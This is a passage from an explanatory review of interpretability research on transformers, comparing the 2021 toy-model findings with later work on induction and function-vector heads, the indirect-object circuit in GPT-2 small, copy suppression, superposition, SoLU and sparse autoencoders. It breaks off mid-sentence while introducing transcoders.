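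The position-based score gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models. The choice of measure therefore explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues. Their 2022 conclusion was about in-context learning in the broader sense, but many readers took it to be about learning tasks from examples.

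The two papers don't agree completely even on the older measure. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models below 160 million parameters, neither kind of head affected the position score much more than random heads did, whereas the 2022 ablations had found strong effects in small models with MLP layers. Yin and Steinhardt did not ablate heads that ranked highly for both roles, and these may have been the ones that mattered.

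The tasks may also explain part of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. Their tasks had only a few possible answers, all of which appeared among the examples, so a head that finds and copies the right label could solve them. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks came from the function-vector research, in which the examples often show a relationship but don't contain the answer. The examples "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing" help with "Egypt", but a model can't get "Cairo" by copying from them.

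### Do function-vector heads grow out of induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training in seven Pythia models, using snapshots that span 143,000 steps. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

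They suggested that induction might be a step toward the more effective mechanism. If so, induction heads would matter for few-shot learning during training, even if a finished large model could work without most of them. They also considered whether these heads do both jobs, with their induction scores falling only because their attention becomes more varied. But heads with low induction scores also mattered for few-shot accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

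To test whether induction is a necessary stage, researchers would need to prevent it during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came close to doing so in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (first titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying*). They trained a model with a billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, but left out of the loss every token that an induction head could predict, which was 31.7% of the tokens. When the pair "urs", "ley" appeared for a second time, for example, the prediction of "ley" did not count towards the loss. They called the method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

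The Hapax model had fewer and weaker induction heads. Its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than that of a model trained normally. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect. After 5,000 steps, the normal model scored 93.7% on this test, the model with random exclusions 93.5%, and the Hapax model 13.3%.

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks that require something other than copying, such as naming capitals or translating words. With ordinary prompts of five examples, the normal model averaged 20.6% and the Hapax model 19.5%. In some tasks, the correct answer also appeared in one of the examples. When the researchers excluded such examples, the normal model's average fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model's rose to 22.1%. The two models learned to do these tasks at similar points in training.

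The Hapax model's lead in the second test may exaggerate its ability. Its training loss counted only positions where the correct next token had not already followed the current token earlier in the text. Training therefore taught it to avoid copying, as well as giving it less reason to copy. That habit would help on a test where the correct answer never appears among the examples. The models' nearly equal average scores on ordinary prompts are safer evidence, although their scores differed widely on some tasks. On three tasks involving whole sentences, the normal model scored 39.2% and the Hapax model 9.4%.

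Function-vector heads still developed in the Hapax model and mattered for these tasks, so they don't need a full set of strong induction heads to develop. Some copying remained, so a weaker form of induction could still have helped. A stricter version of the method, which also excluded near-copies, reduced copying by 89%. The model trained this way had lower average scores on ordinary prompts, but the method excluded more than half of the training tokens and may have removed other useful training.

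The experiment also helped to explain the 2022 score. On all text, the normal model's score jumped early in training as usual, while the Hapax model's got worse. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that can't be predicted by copying an earlier continuation, the normal model's score no longer jumped suddenly, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The jump that first connected induction heads to in-context learning was therefore mostly an improvement in copying. Copying is only one way of using context, but it matters a great deal for predicting ordinary text, where almost a third of tokens complete a pair that has already appeared.

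### Copying against applying a rule

Few-shot accuracy has a similar weakness, because a model can reach the right answer either by copying from an example or by working it out. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which the two methods give different answers. A prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It gives "zud-or-um" as the word for one big zud, then asks for the word for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", but copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

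Of 17 models, six strongly favored the copied answer, eight strongly favored the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

In the copying models, Yang and colleagues disabled the five heads that did most to favour the copied answer. The probability of that answer fell, but the models still preferred it. In a separate experiment, they continued training a small model with a penalty that stopped ten such heads from attending to the misleading ending. The model still never produced the correct form. They chose these heads by their effect on the answer, not by their induction scores, so the result isn't specifically about induction heads. But it makes it less likely that models apply rules by default and copying merely gets in the way. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reached a related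 conclusion from transformers trained on algebra problems whose symbols have no fixed meaning. These models learned induction-style copying and a looser version that allows for reversed order, but the paper argues that reasoning from context is richer than copying.

The timing is also very different from that of the 2022 phase change. In OLMo-2-7B, for which many training snapshots are available, the development took trillions of tokens:

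| Training tokens | What changed in OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|
| 336 to 630 billion | The value named in the question began to influence the answer more than the closest example did |
| About 1.5 trillion | The model began to choose the correct answer from four options more often than chance |
| About 3.6 trillion | The model could write the correct form without being given options |

In Olsson and colleagues' models, the position score stopped changing after about 5 billion tokens. OLMo-2-7B needed hundreds of times as much text before it could reliably use definitions from a prompt, though the comparison is rough because the models are different. A model may still be getting better at using context after its score levels off.

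### What it takes to show a head's job

Most of these experiments remove a head and see what gets worse. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether such tests are enough to establish what a head does. He compared four kinds of evidence:

- removing the head harms a particular behaviour;
- a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output;
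- restoring that output in the same prompt repairs the harm;
- moving the output to a different prompt makes the model carry out the original task there.

Quirke applied the last and most demanding test to heads involved in simple tasks such as arithmetic and dates, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads reduced the probability of correct answers to questions about clock times by a factor of about 6.5, and had much less effect on other kinds of question. Restoring the most important head's normal output while the model processed the prompt undid 82% of the effect on clock-time questions.

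This head seemed to carry general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add, although it looks like a head that selects the calculation. When Quirke moved its output from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them, the model did not switch cleanly to addition. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose more, by 1.338, in a control that used the output from another subtraction prompt.

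None of the heads Quirke tested passed all four tests, though he completed the full transfer test for only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. He did not study induction heads in particular, but his results are a reason for caution about the ablations of induction heads in large models, which mostly provide the first kind of evidence. The last kind of evidence is stronger for function-vector heads, because researchers identified them by moving their outputs between prompts. Quirke's procedure also detected function vectors when the receiving prompt did not specify the task.

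## What else carried over to larger models?

Besides induction heads, the 2021 work produced several simpler patterns, a vocabulary for describing the parts of a transformer, and some methods for interpreting its weights. Most of the patterns and nearly all of the vocabulary reappear in research on larger models, but the methods have needed more correction.

### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

In a toy model, the direct path from embedding to unembedding stores bigrams such as "Barack Obama". Larger transformers have the same path, but it can't always distinguish the order of the words. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Copy Suppression* that GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers often study, uses a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Its direct path is therefore $W_E^{\top} W_E$, which is symmetric if we ignore layer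 normalization, so "Obama" after "Barack" gets the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". The model has to learn the order elsewhere. Researchers who study this model often treat the output of its first MLP layer as each token's "effective embedding", but a bigram table computed from that output includes a layer that the toy models didn't have.

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how well simple statistics describe a complete transformer by comparing its predictions with rules based on counts from its training text. Each rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. It then looks up what usually followed the resulting pattern in the training text. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed that exact phrase, another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed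 "the", any one token, and "dog". The third rule is a skip-trigram with a fixed gap.

For each context, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's. That rule's top prediction matched the model's in 79% of cases for simple children's stories and 68% for Wikipedia. The main model had 160 million parameters, about twice as many as the one-layer models of 2021.

These percentages overstate how well the rules predict the model, because Nguyen picked the best of several hundred rules after seeing what the model predicted. He calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because they don't tell us in advance which one will fit. They also treat the model as a black box. A rule that counts "keep in mind" as a whole phrase has none of the bugs that arise when a head splits a skip-trigram between two circuits. Nguyen's method therefore can't show whether those bugs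 persist in larger models, a question Elhage and colleagues had raised. They expected other effects to partly hide the bugs there.

The results show that much of what a transformer predicts stays close to local word statistics. Early in training, the model's predictions grew closer to rules that use little context. Later they moved away from those rules but kept getting closer to rules that use more context. The rules matched predictions best in contexts where five models, trained on the same text in different orders, agreed with one another, even if those contexts were rare.

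### Choosing between two names

The most detailed evidence about heads comes from a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the two-name task that Adhikari later simplified. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used full prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong name.

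The researchers developed path patching to find the heads responsible. They ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced what one head sent along a chosen path with that head's output from a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the path mattered. Working backwards from the logits, they found 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

| Class of head | What it does in the example | Counterpart in the 2021 toy models |
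|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Records, one place after the first "John", that "John" came before | Previous-token heads |
| Induction | Attends from the second "John" to the token after the first | Induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | Attends from the second "John" to the first | None, though Redwood's two-layer model had heads with similar attention |
| S-inhibition (four heads) | Attends from "to" to the second "John" and steers the name movers away from "John" | None |
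| Name mover (three) | Attends from "to" to "Mary" and copies it | Copying heads |
| Negative name mover (two) | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to | None |
| Backup name mover (eight) | Takes over if the name movers are missing | None |

Copying heads clearly carried over. When researchers calculated what the name mover heads would output if they attended to a single name, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But copying heads in one-layer models attend to whatever could plausibly follow the current token, while name movers depend on other heads for information about which name to avoid.

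The circuit uses all three kinds of composition. The previous-token heads affect the keys of the induction heads. The induction and duplicate-token heads supply values to the S-inhibition heads, which affect the queries of the name movers. Elhage and colleagues had suspected that V-composition would matter more in larger models, and this circuit is at least one case where it does.

In the toy models, induction heads predicted the next token by copying it. In this circuit, their output unexpectedly gives the S-inhibition heads the position where the repeated name first appeared. Wang and colleagues tested this by altering the position signalled by the induction and duplicate-token heads, which lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect. Wang and colleagues didn't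 work out how the induction heads produce the signal.

The 2021 theory allowed for arithmetic on pointers to token positions, but that year's toy models were poorly suited to revealing it because they kept position information out of the residual stream. GPT-2 small puts position information into the residual stream by adding it to the token embeddings.

Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by a surprisingly small 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, took over. This kind of compensation is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them.

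The 26 heads in the circuit alone reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit also helped the researchers construct sentences that cause errors. They reasoned that if the model works by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should make it less accurate. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead produced errors only 0.4% of the time. An explanation should allow predictions like this, although the researchers conceded that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

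In a harder test, the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the gap was as large as 3.09, most of the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out parts of the model that can do the task. They also left the MLP layers in place. Removing any one of these except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of these heads attended to neither name.

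Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small sometimes gets it wrong; in that study, 79.7% of the model's answers were correct. The much higher figure from 2022 measures only how often the model scored the right name above the wrong one.

### Copy suppression

One of the two negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10 (counting both from zero), has a broader role. McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary web text and found that it mainly keeps the model from mistakenly repeating earlier words. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

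The researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, and 80% of the sample fitted this description. When they removed everything the head does except lowering the logits of earlier tokens that the model was already predicting, the head kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's output. They couldn't say exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

Copy suppression explains the negative name movers. Once the name movers have copied "Mary", these heads attend to the earlier "Mary" and reduce the model's prediction of it. Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair, because without the name movers there is less to suppress. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Dropout can't be the whole reason such heads exist, since McDougall and colleagues found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout.

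A two-layer attention-only model has the parts needed for copy suppression. A first-layer head could copy a token into the prediction, and a second-layer head could use that prediction as its query, find the token and lower its logit. In the terms of the 2021 framework, this is Q-composition followed by an OV circuit with negative eigenvalues. The framework can therefore describe a copy-suppression head, but it doesn't imply that training will produce one, and there was no sign of one in the toy models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed.

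### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "first" into "second" and "1" into "2". They tested eight kinds of sequence, including letters and months, and counted a head as a successor head if it favoured the correct next item for more than half the tokens. They found such heads in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

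A one-layer attention-only model could store "Monday… Tuesday" and "first… second" as separate entries in a head's OV circuit, but the successor heads do something more general. Gould and colleagues studied one in Pythia-1.4B and found that the output of the first MLP layer represents an item's place in its sequence separately from the kind of sequence. They could combine the place of the Roman numeral "VII" with the sequence of "Monday" and get "Sunday". There are also features for the last digit, so "2", "32" and "February" share one. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the last digit from the representations of ordinary numbers, and it was also right for 94 of 102 words and letters from the other sequences.

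The separation isn't perfect, because the successor head didn't always give the right next item when the researchers fed it one of their combined representations. But it suggests why the 2021 models didn't reveal this mechanism. Successor heads use representations that come from an MLP layer, which those models lacked. An attention-only model might still learn a successor head, but it would have to build it on plain embeddings. Size was not the obstacle, since the smallest model with a successor head had less than half as many parameters as the one-layer attention-only models.

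### The vocabulary of 2021

Researchers kept the terms that describe a transformer's parts. Gould and colleagues adopted the notation of the 2021 paper. The 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues introduces transformers through the residual stream and explains QK and OV circuits, the direct path and virtual attention heads. The 2021 paper also ignored biases for convenience. This simplification became more realistic because, according to the primer, later models such as Llama, PaLM and OLMo leave biases out of their attention matrices.

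The term "OV circuit" carried over with a narrower meaning, which reflects the difficulty of larger models. Elhage and colleagues used it for the whole product from input tokens to output logits, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$. In their primer, Ferrando and colleagues use it only for the middle part, $W_O W_V$, and call the longer product the "full" OV circuit. The middle part describes what a head does to any vector in the residual stream. The full circuit is based on the assumption that the head reads bare token embeddings and writes straight to the logits, which is a good approximation in a one-layer model and a poor one in the middle of a deep model.

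Path expansion also carried over, mostly as a way to design experiments. Researchers pick one path and interfere with it, as Wang and colleagues did, instead of multiplying out every path on paper. Virtual weights are still the basis for measuring how strongly two heads are connected.

### Reading weights in deeper models

The copy-suppression head reads a sum of the embedding and the outputs of 120 earlier heads and ten MLP layers. A table that begins with the embedding alone covers only a small part of its input. To improve on this, McDougall and colleagues and Gould and colleagues both put the first MLP layer into the OV circuit:

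$$W_U W_O W_V\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

A researcher can run the first MLP layer once on each token in the vocabulary and collect the outputs in a table with one column per token, even though the layer is nonlinear. This doesn't work for later MLP layers, because their input depends on the whole text so far.

The table was informative for the copy-suppression head. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token would place that token among the ten most suppressed. On real text, this was true in 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token. The head's attention was harder to read from the weights, because its queries come from a prediction that earlier layers build up. The researchers used the unembedding vector of a single token in place of that prediction. In the resulting table, 95.7% of tokens matched themselves best, but the researchers warned that this setup doesn't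 fully reflect how the head works in practice.

The composition score, which measures how strongly one head's output feeds into another, has a different weakness. Yamagiwa and colleagues showed that a few strong directions can dominate it. Suppose an earlier head writes with strength 10 along direction $u$ and strength 1 along direction $v$. Head A reads $u$ and $w$, and head B reads $v$ and $w$, always with strength 1. If the three directions are perpendicular, the scores are

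$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.70 \ \text{for A}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.07 \ \text{for B},$$

even though each later head shares exactly one direction with the earlier one.

Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength and uses only the angles between the two heads' sets of directions:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i .$$

The angles $\theta_i$ measure how closely the two sets line up, and $m$ is the number of directions per head, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. In the invented example, the kernel is 1 for both A and B. Ignoring strength also has a drawback, because a head may write so weakly in some direction that the overlap makes no difference.

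On a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel was large only for the links between the two leading previous-token heads and the leading induction head. The composition score detected only one of those links and was fairly high for many other pairs, so it was already noisy without MLP layers or much depth. This noise is a bigger problem in deeper models, which have more pairs of heads to compare. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, compared with 144 in the two-layer model of 2021.

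Across all pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures ranked links similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among the pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the ones a researcher would want to follow up, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. The kernel's strongest links included one from an S-inhibition head to the queries of a name mover. The kernel did less well for V-composition, where only one of the top 20 links joined two heads from known classes.

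There are also theoretical reasons not to judge a model by its separate parts. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied two-layer transformers that complete strings of nested brackets, in which "[()]" is allowed but "([)]" is not. The intuitive solution is to attend to the last unclosed bracket. They proved that a transformer can also solve the task by attending equally to every token. A closed pair of brackets no longer affects what can come next, so the contributions of its two brackets can cancel. In experiments, models with at least 97% accuracy typically didn't show the intuitive attention pattern.

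The main proof puts a six-layer MLP after the attention layer, which is much more processing than an ordinary transformer block provides, so the result may exaggerate how little attention patterns reveal. Wen and colleagues also said that their findings don't contradict research on whole circuits. Elhage and colleagues had similarly warned that someone looking only at the previous-token head's attention in their toy model would never guess that the head was half of an induction mechanism.

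*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the field as having moved from looking at attention patterns to intervening on heads. But interventions can also mislead, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect and makes both look unimportant. For this reason, researchers didn't notice the backup name movers in GPT-2 small until they removed all the name movers at once.

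## Did leaving out the MLP layers hide the hard part?

Elhage and colleagues understood their small models by multiplying out the weights until no intermediate activations remained in the equations. This works only if nothing nonlinear acts on the content of the residual stream, and the MLP layers in a normal transformer apply a nonlinear function to it. By leaving them out, the team may have removed the one part on which its method fails. In that case, we would have learned how to analyze attention, but not whether anyone can reverse-engineer a whole transformer.

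The team soon accepted much of this criticism. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) called the 2021 analysis a special case in which researchers could avoid having to understand activations. They wrote that the nonlinear structure of MLP layers is "not amenable to such tricks".

### Two thirds of the parameters

The share of parameters in the MLP layers follows from the shapes of the matrices. Let $d$ be the length of the vectors in the residual stream. An attention layer has query, key, value and output matrices. Counted over all the heads, each of these has $d^2$ weights, which makes $4d^2$. An MLP layer has one matrix that expands $d$ numbers to $4d$ and another that shrinks them back, which makes $8d^2$. The share of the MLP layer is therefore

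$$\frac{8d^2}{4d^2 + 8d^2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

For GPT-3, with $d = 12{,}288$ and 96 layers, this gives about 58 billion weights for attention and 116 billion for the MLP layers.

The toy models' parameters were distributed very differently. A one-layer model with $d = 768$ has only 2.4 million attention weights, while its embedding and unembedding together have about 77 million. An MLP layer of the usual width would have added only 4.7 million. Size is therefore not what makes such a layer hard to understand.

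Elhage and colleagues estimated that researchers could understand only part of the remaining third of a large model without the MLP layers, because many attention heads interact with those layers. For example, the successor heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" rely on what the first MLP layer writes.

### Where path expansion stops

Path expansion still works up to the entrance of an MLP layer. Once we fix the attention weights, the inputs to the neurons in a one-layer transformer are

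$$a_i = W_I W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \big(W_I W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big)\, t_j .$$

The equation for a neuron's input is the same as the equation for the logits of an attention-only model, with the MLP's input matrix $W_I$ in place of the unembedding. In a model with 12 heads, it gives 13 lists of 50,000 numbers for each neuron. One list contains the effect of every possible current token on the neuron, and each of the other 12 contains the effect of every token that one of the heads might attend to.

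The output side of an MLP layer is also simple. In the last MLP layer of any model, the product $W_U W_O^m$ gives the effect of each neuron on each logit. The difficulty is in the activation function, which turns each neuron's input into its output.

Suppose a neuron receives 1 if the text is in German and another 1 if the current token is "die", which is an article in German and a verb in English. It then subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only when both conditions hold.

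| German text? | Current token "die"? | Input after subtracting 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −1 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

No sum of two separate contributions can produce this column of outputs. In such a sum, the first and last rows would add up to the same total as the two middle rows, but here the totals are 1 and 0, so the neuron must be responding to the combination. Elhage and colleagues found real neurons of this kind in early layers, including separate ones for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

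A layer of such neurons could also fix the bugs in skip-trigrams. One neuron could respond to "keep" together with "in" and raise the probability of "mind", and another could respond to "keep" together with "at" and raise the probability of "bay". The model could then predict both phrases without also predicting "keep in bay".

Heads trained without MLP layers may take on work that they would not do in a normal model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Monosemanticity* that their one-layer transformer used its MLP layer to help predict the "19" in "COVID-19". Attention alone could in principle do this, and in an attention-only model it would have to. The skip-trigram tables of 2021 may therefore include patterns that a normal model divides between its heads and its neurons.

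Freezing the neurons, as researchers froze the attention weights, would not give a useful explanation of an MLP layer. With ReLU, each neuron is either on or off, and the layer is linear as long as the same neurons stay on. But a layer with 512 neurons has $2^{512}$ on-off patterns, a number with 155 digits. Many of these can never occur, but too many would remain for a separate linear explanation of each to be useful.

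The better approach is to find out what each neuron means. The equation above would then explain when the neuron turns on, and its output weights would explain what effect the neuron has. In 2021 the team planned to do this, but it had found few neurons it could interpret.

### More features than neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The vision network InceptionV1 also had such neurons, including one that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, but they seemed much more common in language models.

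The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. It kept only the two most important features when the features were often present, but kept all five when they were rare.

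To see how this is possible, we can picture the five features as arrows from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. The network adds up the arrows of the features that are present. To read a feature, it measures how far the sum points along that feature's arrow. In this version of the example, it then subtracts 0.31 and replaces negative results with zero.

| Features present | Readings for features 1 to 5 | After subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU |
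|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The network clearly recovers a single feature, or two neighbouring features that occur together. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, it misses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent. If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, two or more coincide in only about 2% of the cases where any is present, so the network gains three features in exchange for an occasional error.

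Suppose the first of the two stored numbers is a neuron, and feature 1 points along it. The neuron receives 1.00 from feature 1 and 0.31 from each of features 2 and 5. Someone who looked only at its strongest activations would conclude that it detects feature 1, although it responds to three unrelated features.

Networks can also calculate with features stored in this way. In a second experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each input. The obvious solution needs two neurons per input, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. With three inputs and six neurons, the network learned this solution. A network with 100 inputs and 40 neurons used some neurons for several inputs each, as long as most inputs were zero most of the time.

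One trick it used was to share a neuron unequally between two inputs. For example, a neuron might give its first input a weight of 2 and its second a weight of −½, then pass its result to the two outputs with weights of ½ and 2. If the first input is zero and the second is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to the second output and wrongly adds only ¼ to the first. If the first input is 1 and the second is zero, the activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. Another neuron then pushes the second output below zero, where a final ReLU removes the error, so neither neuron makes sense without the other.

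These networks show that superposition can arise in training, but they don't show that it explains the neurons of a language model. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far the results would generalize. They did notice, though, that many neurons in their networks responded strongly to one main feature and weakly to others, as researchers had already seen in language models.

### Changing the activation function

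Before it had worked out this theory, the team tried to train language models whose neurons would be easier to read. In the first half of 2022, it replaced the usual activation function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

Because the softmax weights add up to one, large activations suppress small ones. SoLU turns the activations (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. SoLU therefore preserves a feature that occupies one neuron but weakens a feature spread over many.

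SoLU alone made models perform about as well as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. The team recovered the loss by adding layer normalization after SoLU. The models then matched ordinary ones at every size, up to 50 billion parameters.

Evaluators spent one or two minutes on each of 660 neurons without knowing which model it came from. They read passages in which the neuron was most active and called it interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the proportion of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

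The team learned a good deal from these neurons about what MLP layers do. Some early neurons respond to words that the vocabulary splits into pieces, such as "Trend" followed by "ing". Neurons in the middle layers respond to more abstract properties, and one was active on numbers only when they counted people. Late neurons help turn words back into pieces, for instance by making "rag" more likely after "st" in "stragglers".

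But Elhage and colleagues also found signs that the extra normalization allowed superposition to return. Suppose a feature produces the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU shrinks them to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). Layer normalization then turns these into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result it would have given without SoLU. The spread-out feature still reaches the rest of the model, but it looks negligible to a researcher who inspects the activations before normalization.

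The measure of success was also weak, because the evaluators saw only each neuron's strongest activations. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it is very active and several others when it is less active. In a later note on the paper, the team wrote that it had become more pessimistic about using this measure to guide model design.

In a February 2023 review of the state of research, Olah reported that another group had also found typical neurons in language models to be polysemantic. He said his team was relieved not to be alone in this. His list of successes included a paper that had identified a single interpretable neuron, which helps a model predict the word "an".

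### The MLP layer put back

In October 2023, the team returned to a one-layer transformer, this time with an MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues called this model "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

By then they had given up on designing models without superposition. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so that features could not share a pattern of activations, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose four features are equally common, each predicts a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off.

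- If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among the other three the rest of the time. Its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
- If the neuron responds to the first two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even where superposition is impossible.

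The team instead trained an ordinary model and looked for the features afterwards. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a long list. If $x$ holds the activations of the neurons, the autoencoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

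The number $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and the vector $d_i$ is its direction. Training penalizes the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. It also penalizes the sum of the $f_i$, which keeps most features at zero on any given token. The main autoencoder learned 4,096 features from 512 neurons, using 8 billion sets of activations.

One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Increasing the feature's activity makes the model more likely to produce Arabic characters. No single neuron corresponds to the feature. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to it, and the neuron that follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different starting point, had a feature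 whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with this one's.

For a broader comparison, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He rated samples from the whole range of activations, which avoided the main weakness of the SoLU ratings. On a scale where scores above 8 meant quite interpretable, the median feature sample scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which meant he could not guess what it represented.

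To test how much of the layer the features captured, the team replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Removing the MLP layer makes the model's predictions worse, and the reconstruction avoided 79% of that damage. An autoencoder with 131,072 features, 256 for every neuron, avoided 94.5%.

Bricken and colleagues warned against taking these percentages as the share of the layer that anyone understands. Some of the features may not be interpretable, and each further percentage point seems to need many more features. The features found also depend on the length of the list. With 512 features, the team found one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three, and with 16,384 many more, so it is hard to say that a list is complete.

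Much of this analysis used the algebra developed in 2021. To find how a feature affects the model's predictions, the team multiplied the feature's direction by the MLP's output weights and the unembedding, as in path expansion. This is nearly exact in a one-layer model, because the final layer normalization is the only nonlinear step between the MLP layer and the logits.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and transcoders

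*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The autoencoders extracted up to 34 million features, which responded to the same concept in different languages and in images. This answered doubts about whether the method would work beyond small models. But the features came from the residual stream in the middle of the model, not from an MLP layer. They describe the information present at that point, but not how earlier MLP layers computed it or how later ones use it.

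Tracing a computation through an MLP layer was still hard, even with a good list of features. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a researcher who follows one feature through the layer has to account for all of those neurons.

A transcoder avoids this by replacing the layer. A sparse autoencoder takes in a set of activations and reproduces the same activations. A transcoder takes in what the MLP layer receives and imitates what the layer puts out:

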